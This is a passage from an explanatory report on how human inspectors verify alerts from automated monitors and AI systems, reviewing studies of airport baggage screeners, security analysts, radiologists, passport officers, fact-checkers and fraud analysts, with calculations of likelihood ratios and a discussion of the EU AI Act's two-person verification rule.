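With the typical detector, the screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. They did much better with complete bombs, finding 79% to 88% whichever detector they had, far more than the weakest detector flagged. The product rule doesn't cap the combined sensitivity of screener and detector here, because screeners look at every bag and can find a bomb the detector missed.

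The screeners also cleared most of the false alarms, so the share of harmless bags they sent to a second search was roughly the same for all three detectors, even though one raised four times as many false alarms as the others.

Hügli and colleagues describe the dismissals as a strong cry-wolf effect, and CASRA points out that screeners acted on about the same share of alarms as were correct. This match is only weak evidence of the probability matching described earlier, because if 30% of alarms are correct, a perfect inspector will confirm 30% of them, and so will someone who picks 30% at random. To tell them apart, a researcher has to count confirmations of correct and false alarms separately. The screeners confirmed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random.

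Screeners may also have dismissed the explosives because they looked closely at the framed lump and mistook it for cheese. They were less confident about bare explosives than about bombs, which fits this explanation. Fewer false alarms would help a screener who has stopped paying attention, but not one who can't recognise the explosive.

CASRA recommends a remedy that works in either case. If fewer than half of the alarms are correct, screeners should have clear instructions to send every flagged bag to a second search, or the system should do it automatically. The second search tests the bag itself, so the decision no longer depends on a screener's judgement of an image. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) had also suggested considering automatic decisions. Searching 20% of bags is impractical, but simulations suggest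 that airports could search 5% without extra staff, and newer scanners may have false alarm rates that low.

Explosives were also more common in the experiment than they are at checkpoints. CASRA estimates that real or simulated explosives appear in 1% to 2% of checkpoint images, and nearly all of these are tests. At that rate, between 4% and 8% of the typical detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment. Screeners at work may well dismiss more of the correct alarms than screeners in the experiment did.

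An alarm can also draw a screener's attention away from a threat. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 images, 24% of which contained a bomb, gun or knife. The simulated detector flagged 75% of the bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms. These were all on harmless bags for one group, and all on bags with a gun or knife outside the red frame for another. A third group had half of each.

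Screeners missed about 8 percentage points more knives when frames marked the wrong part of a bag. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear. The scope of rejection explains this, because a screener can be right that the framed object isn't an explosive and still let through a knife a few centimetres away.

The same screeners judged the alarms well, confirming far more of the correct ones than the incorrect ones. They found 90% to 93% of the bombs, including most of those the detector missed. However, 12% of these images contained bombs, and Huegli and colleagues expect wrongly placed frames to do more harm on the job, where threats are much rarer.

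Screeners vary a great deal in accuracy. A team at Sandia has collected data from more than 1,000 US screeners at 10 airports and tried to predict their accuracy from tests of eyesight, attention, spatial reasoning and general intelligence. See and colleagues report that no combination of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy. Employers therefore have to measure an inspector's work to know how good the inspector is.

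### Fictitious threats on the screen

US airports measure screeners' accuracy with seeded cases, a practice called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software shows a message that it was fictitious. If not, the software records a miss. This tests screeners during a normal shift, with the usual queue and noise, and gives them practice at spotting things they would otherwise almost never see.

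Because the pictures come from a library, screeners may come to recognise individual ones. They may also notice when an object doesn't fit naturally among the things around it. In either case, they will score higher on fictitious threats than on real ones.

The method may also be a poor measure of how screeners handle alarms. If the software inserts the picture after the explosives detector has analysed the bag, no red frame will appear around the fictitious bomb, and the score will measure only unaided inspection. Measuring verification would require the software to put a frame around some of the planted bombs and someone to count how often screeners cleared the framed ones.

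Projected threats test only whether inspectors spot threats on the X-ray screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. These tests covered body scanners and hand searches as well as X-rays, so they don't contradict better scores on projected images. But they show that a checkpoint can perform much worse than those scores suggest.

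Seeding also makes threats less rare. CASRA estimates that projection raises the share of images with a prohibited item to between 2% and 4%. The scores therefore come from screeners who know they will see several threats in every few hundred bags, and the scores might be lower without seeding.

### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggested that people searching for rare things want more evidence before they report one and give up the search sooner.

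The effect also occurs among professionals at work. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a US hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A test that uses many faulty cases to save time can therefore make inspectors look much more accurate than they are at work.

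By this reasoning, a good monitor should make the inspector more accurate than they would be on the full stream, even if most of its alerts are false. In the running example, one flagged record in 12 is faulty, which is close to Wolfe's middle condition, where people missed 16% of targets.

The effect may be smaller with alerts for two reasons. Giving up a search early matters less if the alert gives the exact location. The evidence may also be so clear that the inspector's expectations hardly affect the decision. In the chemical plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who could open a conclusive picture made the right decision on 98% of alarms even when only a tenth of them were correct.

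Inspectors' expectations can influence their judgments more with other alerts. Fault-free records are flagged because they resemble faulty ones, so they are harder to tell from real faults than a random fault-free record would be. An inspector who has just cleared eleven lookalikes may clear the twelfth record too, even if it has a real fault. The effect also appears with text. In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people process 300 simulated emails, and attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

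These tasks work very differently, which limits how neatly the evidence can be summarized, but the pattern suggests that the effect carries over when the evidence is ambiguous and largely disappears when it is conclusive. A direct test would put the same ambiguous alerts into several queues with different shares of correct alerts. Counting all confirmations wouldn't be enough, since even a perfect inspector confirms fewer alerts when fewer are correct.

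Wolfe and colleagues did find that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on their mistakes, and that this improvement lasted after targets became rare again. Seeded cases could serve the same purpose, but an inspector's performance just after such practice is not representative of their ordinary performance.

### Security analysts' verdicts and reasons

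Most of these experiments record only whether the inspector's verdict was right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) also asked inspectors to explain their verdicts. In April 2025 they tested 12 full-time analysts at one security operations centre in the German-speaking part of Europe. The analysts judged six cases based on alarms that the centre's own systems had raised some weeks earlier. They used their usual tools and had 30 minutes in total, or about five minutes a case.

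For each case, the analysts had to say whether the alarm was real and explain why in their own words. Three researchers then graded the explanations. They agreed on 82% of the grades and settled the rest by discussion.

| Case | Researchers' answer | Right verdicts, out of 12 | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own security scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Network traffic from software developers | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
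| Attempt to contact an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated data from an unstable Wi-Fi connection | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a computer | Real | 10 | 4 |

In total, 60 of the 72 verdicts (83%) were right. The analysts gave reasons for 57 of these, and 22 of the reasons (39%) named the real cause. (The figures for the individual cases add up to 23, not 22.) Someone who called every case a false alarm would have been right 67% of the time, so 83% is less impressive than it sounds. Separate rates for real and false alarms are more useful. The analysts recognised 79% of the real alarms and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, close to the rates for the inspector in the running example.

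The researchers' answer key may also contain errors. They classed the Windows case as a false alarm, but a footnote says that the computer should never have produced this traffic and calls it a true alarm. If the footnote is correct, the nine analysts who dismissed the alarm were wrong and the other three were right. Because there were only six cases, this one change would lower the overall score considerably, to 75%.

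Analysts often blamed their difficulties on missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment list. The three who did best compared several sources. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one analyst with more than ten years in computing gave some of the weakest.

The analysts were short of time and may have known more than they wrote down, which could account for some of the poor explanations. The grading was also strict. The researchers rejected every explanation for a wrong verdict, as well as remarks such as "everything is normal", because they would fit any false alarm. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided many of the verdicts.

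A correct verdict is equally useful for the alert at hand whatever the analyst's reason for it. Overall, the analysts did better than guessing, because they confirmed real alarms about eight times as often as false ones. An analyst may recognise normal developer traffic from experience without being able to explain how.

A wrong reason causes problems for a colleague who takes over the case or an engineer who adjusts the rule behind the alarm, because both need to know what happened. A second person can also check a reason against the logs, which they can't do with a verdict alone. Some analysts only repeated the alert, for example by writing "Suspected Botnet", so it is unclear whether they had verified it or only complied with it.

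A wrong reason can also lead to a wrong verdict next time. One of the weakest analysts explained a decision by saying "action was prevented, it is OK". The same reasoning could lead an analyst to dismiss two real alarms, for the contact with the attacker's server and for the malicious script, because the security software had blocked those too.

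## How far the alert shapes the inspector's verdict

A single verdict doesn't show whether the inspector checked the alert or simply agreed with the machine. Telling the two apart requires the inspector's verdicts on many alerts.

### The likelihood ratio of a confirmation

An inspector's verdict adds information only if the inspector confirms correct alerts more often than false ones. In this sense, a verdict can be independent of the alert even when the inspector has read the alert and agrees with it.

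The likelihood ratio measures how much an inspector's confirmation raises the odds of a fault. It is the share of correct alerts the inspector confirms divided by the share of false alerts the inspector confirms. In the running example it is 16, so a confirmation raises the chance of a fault from 8.3% to 59%.

The inspector rejects 20% of correct flags and 95% of false ones, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.21 and lowers the chance of a fault from 8.3% to 1.9%. A record whose flag the inspector rejects is still about 19 times as likely to contain a fault as a record chosen at random from the stream.

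An inspector who accepts 75% of all alerts, correct or not, has a ratio of 1, and like the coin-tosser described earlier, does nothing to separate correct alerts from incorrect ones. The ratio can't be judged from the acceptance rate without also knowing how many of the alerts were correct, so a manager who sees one alert in four rejected might mistake this inspector for a careful one.

### Video ads with the findings shown and hidden

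That missing number is the main difficulty in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), a study of a company that uses AI to generate 15-second ads for online shops. AI monitors, which the paper calls "judges", compare each ad with the product's photos and listing to find mistakes such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. Reviewers see the findings on screen and must accept or reject each one. Accepting a finding copies it into the reviewer's answer.

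Five reviewers reviewed 120 ads this way. Two people then reviewed 60 of the same ads with the findings hidden. One was new to the ads, and the other had reviewed them with the findings about two weeks earlier.

| Share of 280 scenes marked "product wrong" | Findings shown | Findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the first reviewers, and average of the two later ones | 58% | 26% |
| The person who reviewed the ads both ways | 57% | 19% |

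Reviewers may have trusted the monitor too much. They accepted 75% of its findings about products. On 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled without seeing any findings, only 26 of the monitor's 56 flags (46%) were correct. If that figure held for the reviewed ads, reviewers must have accepted at least 54% of the false findings to reach 75%, even if they accepted every correct one. Their likelihood ratio, the rate at which they accepted correct findings divided by the rate at which they accepted false ones, would be at most 1.9.

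Alternatively, people may have overlooked real defects until the monitor pointed them out. The monitor flagged 70% of scenes in the reviewed ads but only 47% of the separately labelled ones, which suggests that the reviewed ads were worse. On the labelled scenes, it flagged 90% of the defective ones and 33% of the sound ones. If those rates also held for the reviewed ads, about 65% of the reviewed scenes were defective and 84% of the flags were correct. Reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags would then have accepted slightly too few, and those who worked without the monitor's findings would have missed more than half of the defects.

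But the monitor may instead have raised more false alarms on these products. If the reviewed scenes were defective as often as the labelled ones (24%) and the monitor still caught 90% of defects, it must have flagged 64% of the sound scenes, and only 31% of its flags would have been correct. Nobody labelled the reviewed scenes without seeing the findings, so the data fit either explanation. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the acceptance is over-trust.

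Some of their other results show that reviewers did not simply agree with the flags. Reviewers rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on a product but only 61% of those about its shape, colour or markings. Garbled text is easy to verify because anyone can see it once they know where to look.

The verdicts without findings aren't a reliable standard either. The person who reviewed the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads reviewed with the findings hidden, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings shown, the same person's marks had stayed between 50% and 61%. Haste doesn't explain the whole gap, because even in the slower reviews without findings, those of at least 4.1 minutes, 35% of scenes were marked, compared with 65% by the earlier majority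 on the same ads.

The two people who worked without findings agreed about products only a little more than chance would predict, with an agreement score of 0.17. Reviewers who saw the findings scored 0.61 on a similar measure. The findings could have raised agreement by helping reviewers see the same real defects or by leading them to copy the same mistakes.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the two readings. The company could attach invented findings to scenes it knew to be sound and count how many of the findings reviewers accepted. That would directly measure the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which reviewers accept false findings.

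### Wrong suggestions on medical scans

Medical researchers have run experiments of this kind, mostly to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict instead of examining the case oneself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

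| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones but still misrated over half of the mammograms.

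These figures probably overstate the effect of the suggestions. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't compare the results with readings without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misrated anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the experiment it discusses tested the response to supposed AI advice rather than to a system in use.

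A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, with and without the AI's marks. Some marks were on harmless features, such as the slight widening where one artery leaves another. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

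False marks don't always lead to false confirmations. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study from July 2026 in which 10 readers judged mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But where the AI had wrongly marked a healthy breast, their false alarm rate fell too, from 79% to 61%. On one of these mammograms, six of the 10 readers raised a false alarm without AI and only two did with it. The AI had given its marks on that mammogram low scores, 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

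The fall in both rates could also be explained by the order of the rounds. The readers always worked without AI first, and they may have become generally less willing to report anything by the second round. Eye-tracking gives some support to automation bias, because readers looked less intently at the cancers that the AI had missed, but the differences were small. The average fixation, for example, lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

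### Faces that software selects

A machine can also influence an inspector's verdict without producing one itself, by selecting what the inspector sees. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) examines a check that Australian passport officers use against identity fraud. Software compares the photo in a new application with more than a million passport photos and shows the officer the eight most similar faces. The officer decides whether one of them is the applicant, who may already hold a passport under another name.

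The test used real passport photos, and half of the lists contained an older photo of the applicant. Students judged 47.6% of the lists correctly. Officers who did this check as part of their daily work got 48.1% right, and more experienced officers did no better than newer ones. Only the seven specialist examiners did clearly better, at 69.1%. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%.

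The software showed no verdict or score, so these errors don't measure automation bias. They come partly from the age of the photos, since the older picture of an adult was nearly 10 years old on average. But people also made many errors on lists without the applicant, where ageing can't be the reason. White and colleagues think searching such a large database made the task harder, because the software found strangers who looked remarkably like the applicant.

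Other experiments did give people a label with a verdict on each pair of faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people usually did worse with a wrong label than with no label. When the two photos showed different people and the label gave no answer, they were right only 40% to 69% of the time, depending on the experiment.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, used the real output of a system that was right about every pair in the test. Participants could have scored 100% by copying the system, but none scored that high, so in this case they lost accuracy by trusting it too little.

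### When the monitor and the inspector share their evidence

An inspector who isn't swayed by the alert may still repeat the monitor's mistakes if both rely on the same evidence. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this by having people watch a system for abnormal states with the help of an alarm. The person and the alarm received the same, partly different or entirely separate information. The more information they shared, the worse they were together at telling abnormal states from normal ones. The alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information overlapped, and Elvers and Elrif thought such overlap was more typical of real workplaces.

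A calculation with signal detection theory shows why. Suppose that faults and sound cases are equally common, and that two observers would each be right 69% of the time alone. If random disturbances affect what each of them sees, averaging their evidence cancels part of the disturbance:

- With unrelated disturbances, the two together are right 76% of the time.
- With a correlation of 0.5 between the disturbances, they are right 72% of the time.
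- With identical disturbances, they are right 69% of the time, so the second observer adds nothing.

An actual alarm would help less than this, because it passes on only a yes or no instead of the strength of its evidence.

Likewise, in the earlier invoice example, the monitor might misread a blurred scan as $4,180, and an inspector who checks the alert against the same scan may well misread it too. Asking the supplier for the amount would provide separate evidence. Using the same evidence matters less when the inspector interprets it better than the monitor does, as when an analyst recognises that "drop table" refers to furniture.

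### How much a person contributes to a decision

Companies and governments often promise to keep a person "in the loop" of automated decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate how much that person contributes, with autonomous weapons as its main example.

Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. If X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's output, then

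human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision before the machine's output is known, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The share is 0 for someone who always follows the machine, because its output determines the decision, and 1 for someone whose decisions are unrelated to its output.

The person's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about their verdict that remains once the machine's label is known, which is different from the proportion of cases in which they overrule the machine. Suppose a machine labels half of all cases faulty and a person overrules it in a random tenth of cases. The entropy of the person's verdict is 1 bit before the label is known and 0.47 bits afterward, so the person's share is 47%.

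The example also shows that the human share measures influence, not accuracy. Over the 100,000 records, the inspector's share is about 41%. Someone who confirmed the same number of flags by drawing lots would have the same share, because the formula doesn't include whether there was a fault. Yet the inspector's likelihood ratio is 16 and the lot-drawer's is 1. A regulator who used the human share alone to judge whether oversight was meaningful would rate the two equally.

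In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) then compared the model with people's behaviour. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items based on the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but some good and defective items had similar lengths. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified each item. The weaker system was right about 69% of the time and the stronger one 87%. The researchers set the overlap in lengths so that the students' own ability to classify the items had the same two levels.

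| Student | System | Human share if the student used the system optimally | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted most of the results fairly well, except that weaker students using the stronger system contributed nearly four times as much to the verdict as they should have. Their performance with the system was equivalent to being right about 84% of the time, so they would have done better to follow its alert light every time.

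This is the opposite of automation bias, and it happened even though the students learned after every item whether they had been right. They could see the rectangle and perhaps found it hard to disregard. The radiologists could also see the images, but they got no such feedback, according to the experiment's published description. They followed wrong suggestions far too often. People evidently have no fixed tendency to trust machines too much or too little, so an employer has to measure the tendency for each task.

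### Judging before seeing the alert

One way to keep an alert from swaying inspectors is to have them record a verdict before seeing it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their ratings, giving reasons for each change. They changed ratings about equally often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement, and for other or unclear reasons. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason.

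Even when inspectors judge a case before seeing the alert, the alert can still change their verdict, but comparing their first and final verdicts shows its effect. With a reliable answer key, a hospital could count how many changes were from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

However, as in any blind review, the company has to mix in unflagged cases. If it added one unflagged record for each flagged one in the running example, the inspector would have twice as much to read, and only about one record in 24 would be faulty instead of one in 12. The experiments on rare targets suggest that the inspector might then miss more of the faulty records.

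An inspector who had to give a first verdict before seeing the alert would also not know where the suspected fault was, and would have to search all 400 steps of a record. A company could limit this extra work by asking for a first verdict on only a small random sample of cases. That would be enough to estimate how far its alerts change verdicts, but the alerts could still influence verdicts on the other cases.

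### Hiding the verdict or the score

Hiding the machine's verdict prevents wrong suggestions from misleading people but also loses the benefit of correct ones. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time with a correct suggestion and 20% with a wrong one. If they would be right 65% of the time with no suggestion, which the experiment didn't measure, showing suggestions would improve their accuracy only if more than 75% of the suggestions were correct (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65). If very experienced radiologists would also be right 65% of the time with no suggestion, the threshold for them would be about 53%.

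Most monitors that look for rare faults fall far below either threshold, so the same display could help with one monitor and do harm with another. This doesn't prove that their verdicts should be hidden, because people who know that most alerts are false tend to trust them less, and because a missed fault may be much worse than a false alarm.

Hiding only the score still leaves the verdict visible to the inspector. Mueller and colleagues compared people who saw a face recognition system's similarity score with people who saw only "match" or "no match". Both groups were equally accurate, but seeing only the verdict made people more inclined to answer "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people, so this inclination would let some impostors through.

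According to RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch recommends showing users the probability of each possible output, teaching them how the system produces its outputs and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. His mammography experiment didn't test any of these measures.

### A second person

If two inspectors with the running example's rates check each flag independently and the company acts only when both confirm it, their likelihood ratios multiply to 256. Both confirm about 58 of the 90 correct flags and two or three of the 999 false ones, so 96% of the flags confirmed by both are correct, compared with 59% for one inspector. However, the number of correct flags rejected rises from 18 to 32.

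| Rule | Correct flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Share of confirmations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| Both must confirm | 58 | 2.5 | 96% |
| Either may confirm | 86 | 97 | 47% |
| The second copies the first | 72 | 50 | 59% |

Requiring two inspectors to confirm an alert makes most sense where acting on a false one does serious harm, such as the arrest of an innocent person. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require this for some biometric identification, for example when software compares faces on a station's cameras with a database. The organisation that uses the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider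 it disproportionate.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers biometric identification.

Separate verification prevents the second person from copying the first, but the Article doesn't require hiding the software's match from either of them. If the software has found a stranger who closely resembles the suspect, both people will see the same misleading resemblance and know that the software produced the match. Their errors will overlap, so the true result will lie between the second and fourth rows of the table.

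Two independent reviewers can cause the opposite problem when the task is hard. The two reviewers who saw the video ads without findings marked 33% and 19% of scenes as having a wrong product. Given how little they agreed, they must have marked only about 10% of scenes in common. If the company had acted only on those scenes, it would have passed many ads that one reviewer thought defective, and it had no independent labels to show which reviewer was right.

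## Whether more detailed alerts lead to better verdicts

More detail in an alert gives the inspector more to check, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Researchers have compared these effects by giving people the same or similar cases with different amounts of detail in the alerts.

### Pointing to evidence and arguing for the alert

Some details show the inspector where to find evidence or what to compare. In the invoice example, "Step 212 enters $1,480, but invoice 883 reads $4,180" gives the inspector two numbers to look up. Other details are reasons to believe the alert. "Agents often swap digits when they copy amounts, and this entry fits the pattern" may well be true, but it gives the inspector nothing to look up. Many explanations contain both kinds of detail.

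Detail that points inspectors to the evidence should help them confirm correct alerts and reject false ones, if the evidence differs between the two. An argument that the alert is correct may sound just as convincing when the alert is false, so it could lead inspectors to confirm more alerts of both kinds.

When most alerts are false, adding even a weak argument to each one can make confirmations much less reliable. The inspector in the running example confirms 80% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. Suppose the added arguments persuade the inspector to confirm a tenth of the flags they would otherwise have rejected, whether correct or false. The confirmation rates rise to 82% for correct flags and 14.5% for false ones. Across the 1,089 flags, the inspector confirms about two more real faults and 95 more false flags, and the share of confirmations that are correct falls from 59% to 34%.

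However, when most alerts in a test are correct, such an argument can raise overall accuracy simply by making people agree more often, so overall accuracy can hide the harm.

### Sources and explanations in fact-checking

Fact-checking allows an unusually clear comparison, because researchers can give one group the evidence and another group an argument based on it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

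One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages, about 1,900 words in all, retrieved by a search program. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had received the same passages and gave its own verdict on the claim.

| Shown with the claim | Right verdicts, all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 61% | 49% |
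| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read the explanation took 1.0 minutes per claim, compared with 2.5 for those who read the passages, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had seen neither. Some said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

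The two groups did equally well overall only because ChatGPT was correct on 78% of the claims. Based on the figures in the table, explanations lead to better verdicts than passages when more than about 70% of the explanations are right, and to worse verdicts when fewer are. Most monitors that look for rare faults are right far less than 70% of the time.

Si and colleagues also tried two remedies: having ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false, and showing its explanation together with the passages. Both made people less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong, but neither produced better verdicts than the passages alone. When arguing that the Neptune claim was false, ChatGPT said that more than one spacecraft must have visited because future missions had been proposed, and that 14 moons contradicted "more than 13".

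This experiment used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which is now very old. A current model would make fewer mistakes of that kind, so more of its explanations would be right, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to notice. The 35% could therefore be higher or lower today.

### Explaining a score by its inputs

Many monitors compute a risk score from a list of inputs. A feature attribution shows how much each input raised or lowered the score. SHAP, a popular method, calculates this with a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

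Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people tell correct alerts from false ones. In their first experiment, 102 students judged ten alerts from a model that used five facts about a person to flag those earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged each alert twice, first with only the facts and the model's confidence score, then with the SHAP values as well. Their accuracy went from 59% to 61%. The difference wasn't significant, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than five percentage points.

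A second experiment with 57 people used predictions about pupils' maths results, based on 13 facts instead of five. SHAP again made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. The data on time didn't meet the assumptions of the statistical test, so they don't support any conclusion about speed.

The SHAP values did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the values mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see them. In the first experiment, one group of students noticed that a person's capital gain had lowered the model's score. This seemed backwards to them, so they discounted the score. Explanations are supposed to expose bad reasons in this way, but here they didn't lead to better verdicts.

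One likely cause is that participants could already see every fact that the SHAP values referred to. The only new information was how heavily the model had weighed each fact, which isn't evidence of what the person earns.

### Three fraud analysts, twice

Fraud analysts have a harder job because they have many more details to look through. An online shop's software typically accepts payments with a low risk score, declines those with a high one, and sends the rest to a person. Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts payments with scores in between. The analysts saw the payment details alone, the details with the score, or the details with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs that had moved the score most, with those suggesting fraud in red and the others in green. Each list came from one of three programs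 (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, then ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts and payments they had not seen before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate in the middle band, compared with half in the earlier experiment. Analysts could also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. As a control, some payments came with sham explanations, which listed either random inputs or useless ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

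The likelihood ratios in the table treat a declined payment as a confirmed alert.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Likelihood ratio, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Likelihood ratio, 2022 | Mean time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 2.3 | 77% | 2.6 | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51% | 1.3 | 82% | 4.1 | 51 s |
| With LIME | 59% | 2.7 | 83% | 4.8 | 58 s |
| With SHAP | 60% | 2.6 | 82% | 3.6 | 67 s |
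| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 2.0 | 81% | 3.3 | 66 s |
| With random inputs | – | – | 83% | 3.9 | 56 s |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81% | 3.1 | 62 s |

In the 2021 study, showing analysts only the score lowered their accuracy to barely above chance, and adding explanations seemed to recover most of the loss. But the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were. In their own experiment, the score improved analysts' performance, and adding explanations brought no measurable further improvement. Sham explanations did about as well as real ones, so the content of the real ones probably contributed little.

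Accuracy is a poor measure here because, with 15% fraud, someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated the revenue the shop would lose through wrong decisions. The loss was 8.9% of the possible total with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with real explanations, again without a significant difference.

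Explanations may have done some harm. Analysts declined 49% of the frauds when they saw the score alone, but only 38% to 41% with real explanations and 30% with irrelevant ones. Each version included only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be due to chance, but a drop that large would matter to a shop.

Explanations also slowed the analysts down. Excluding the ten minutes that the table counts for every payment sent to a senior colleague, they spent about 38 seconds on a payment with the score alone and 42 to 49 seconds with a real explanation. They went through the versions in order, with the sham explanations last, and may have learned to ignore the list by then. That would make the sham explanations look less harmful than they are.

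### Marked words and written descriptions

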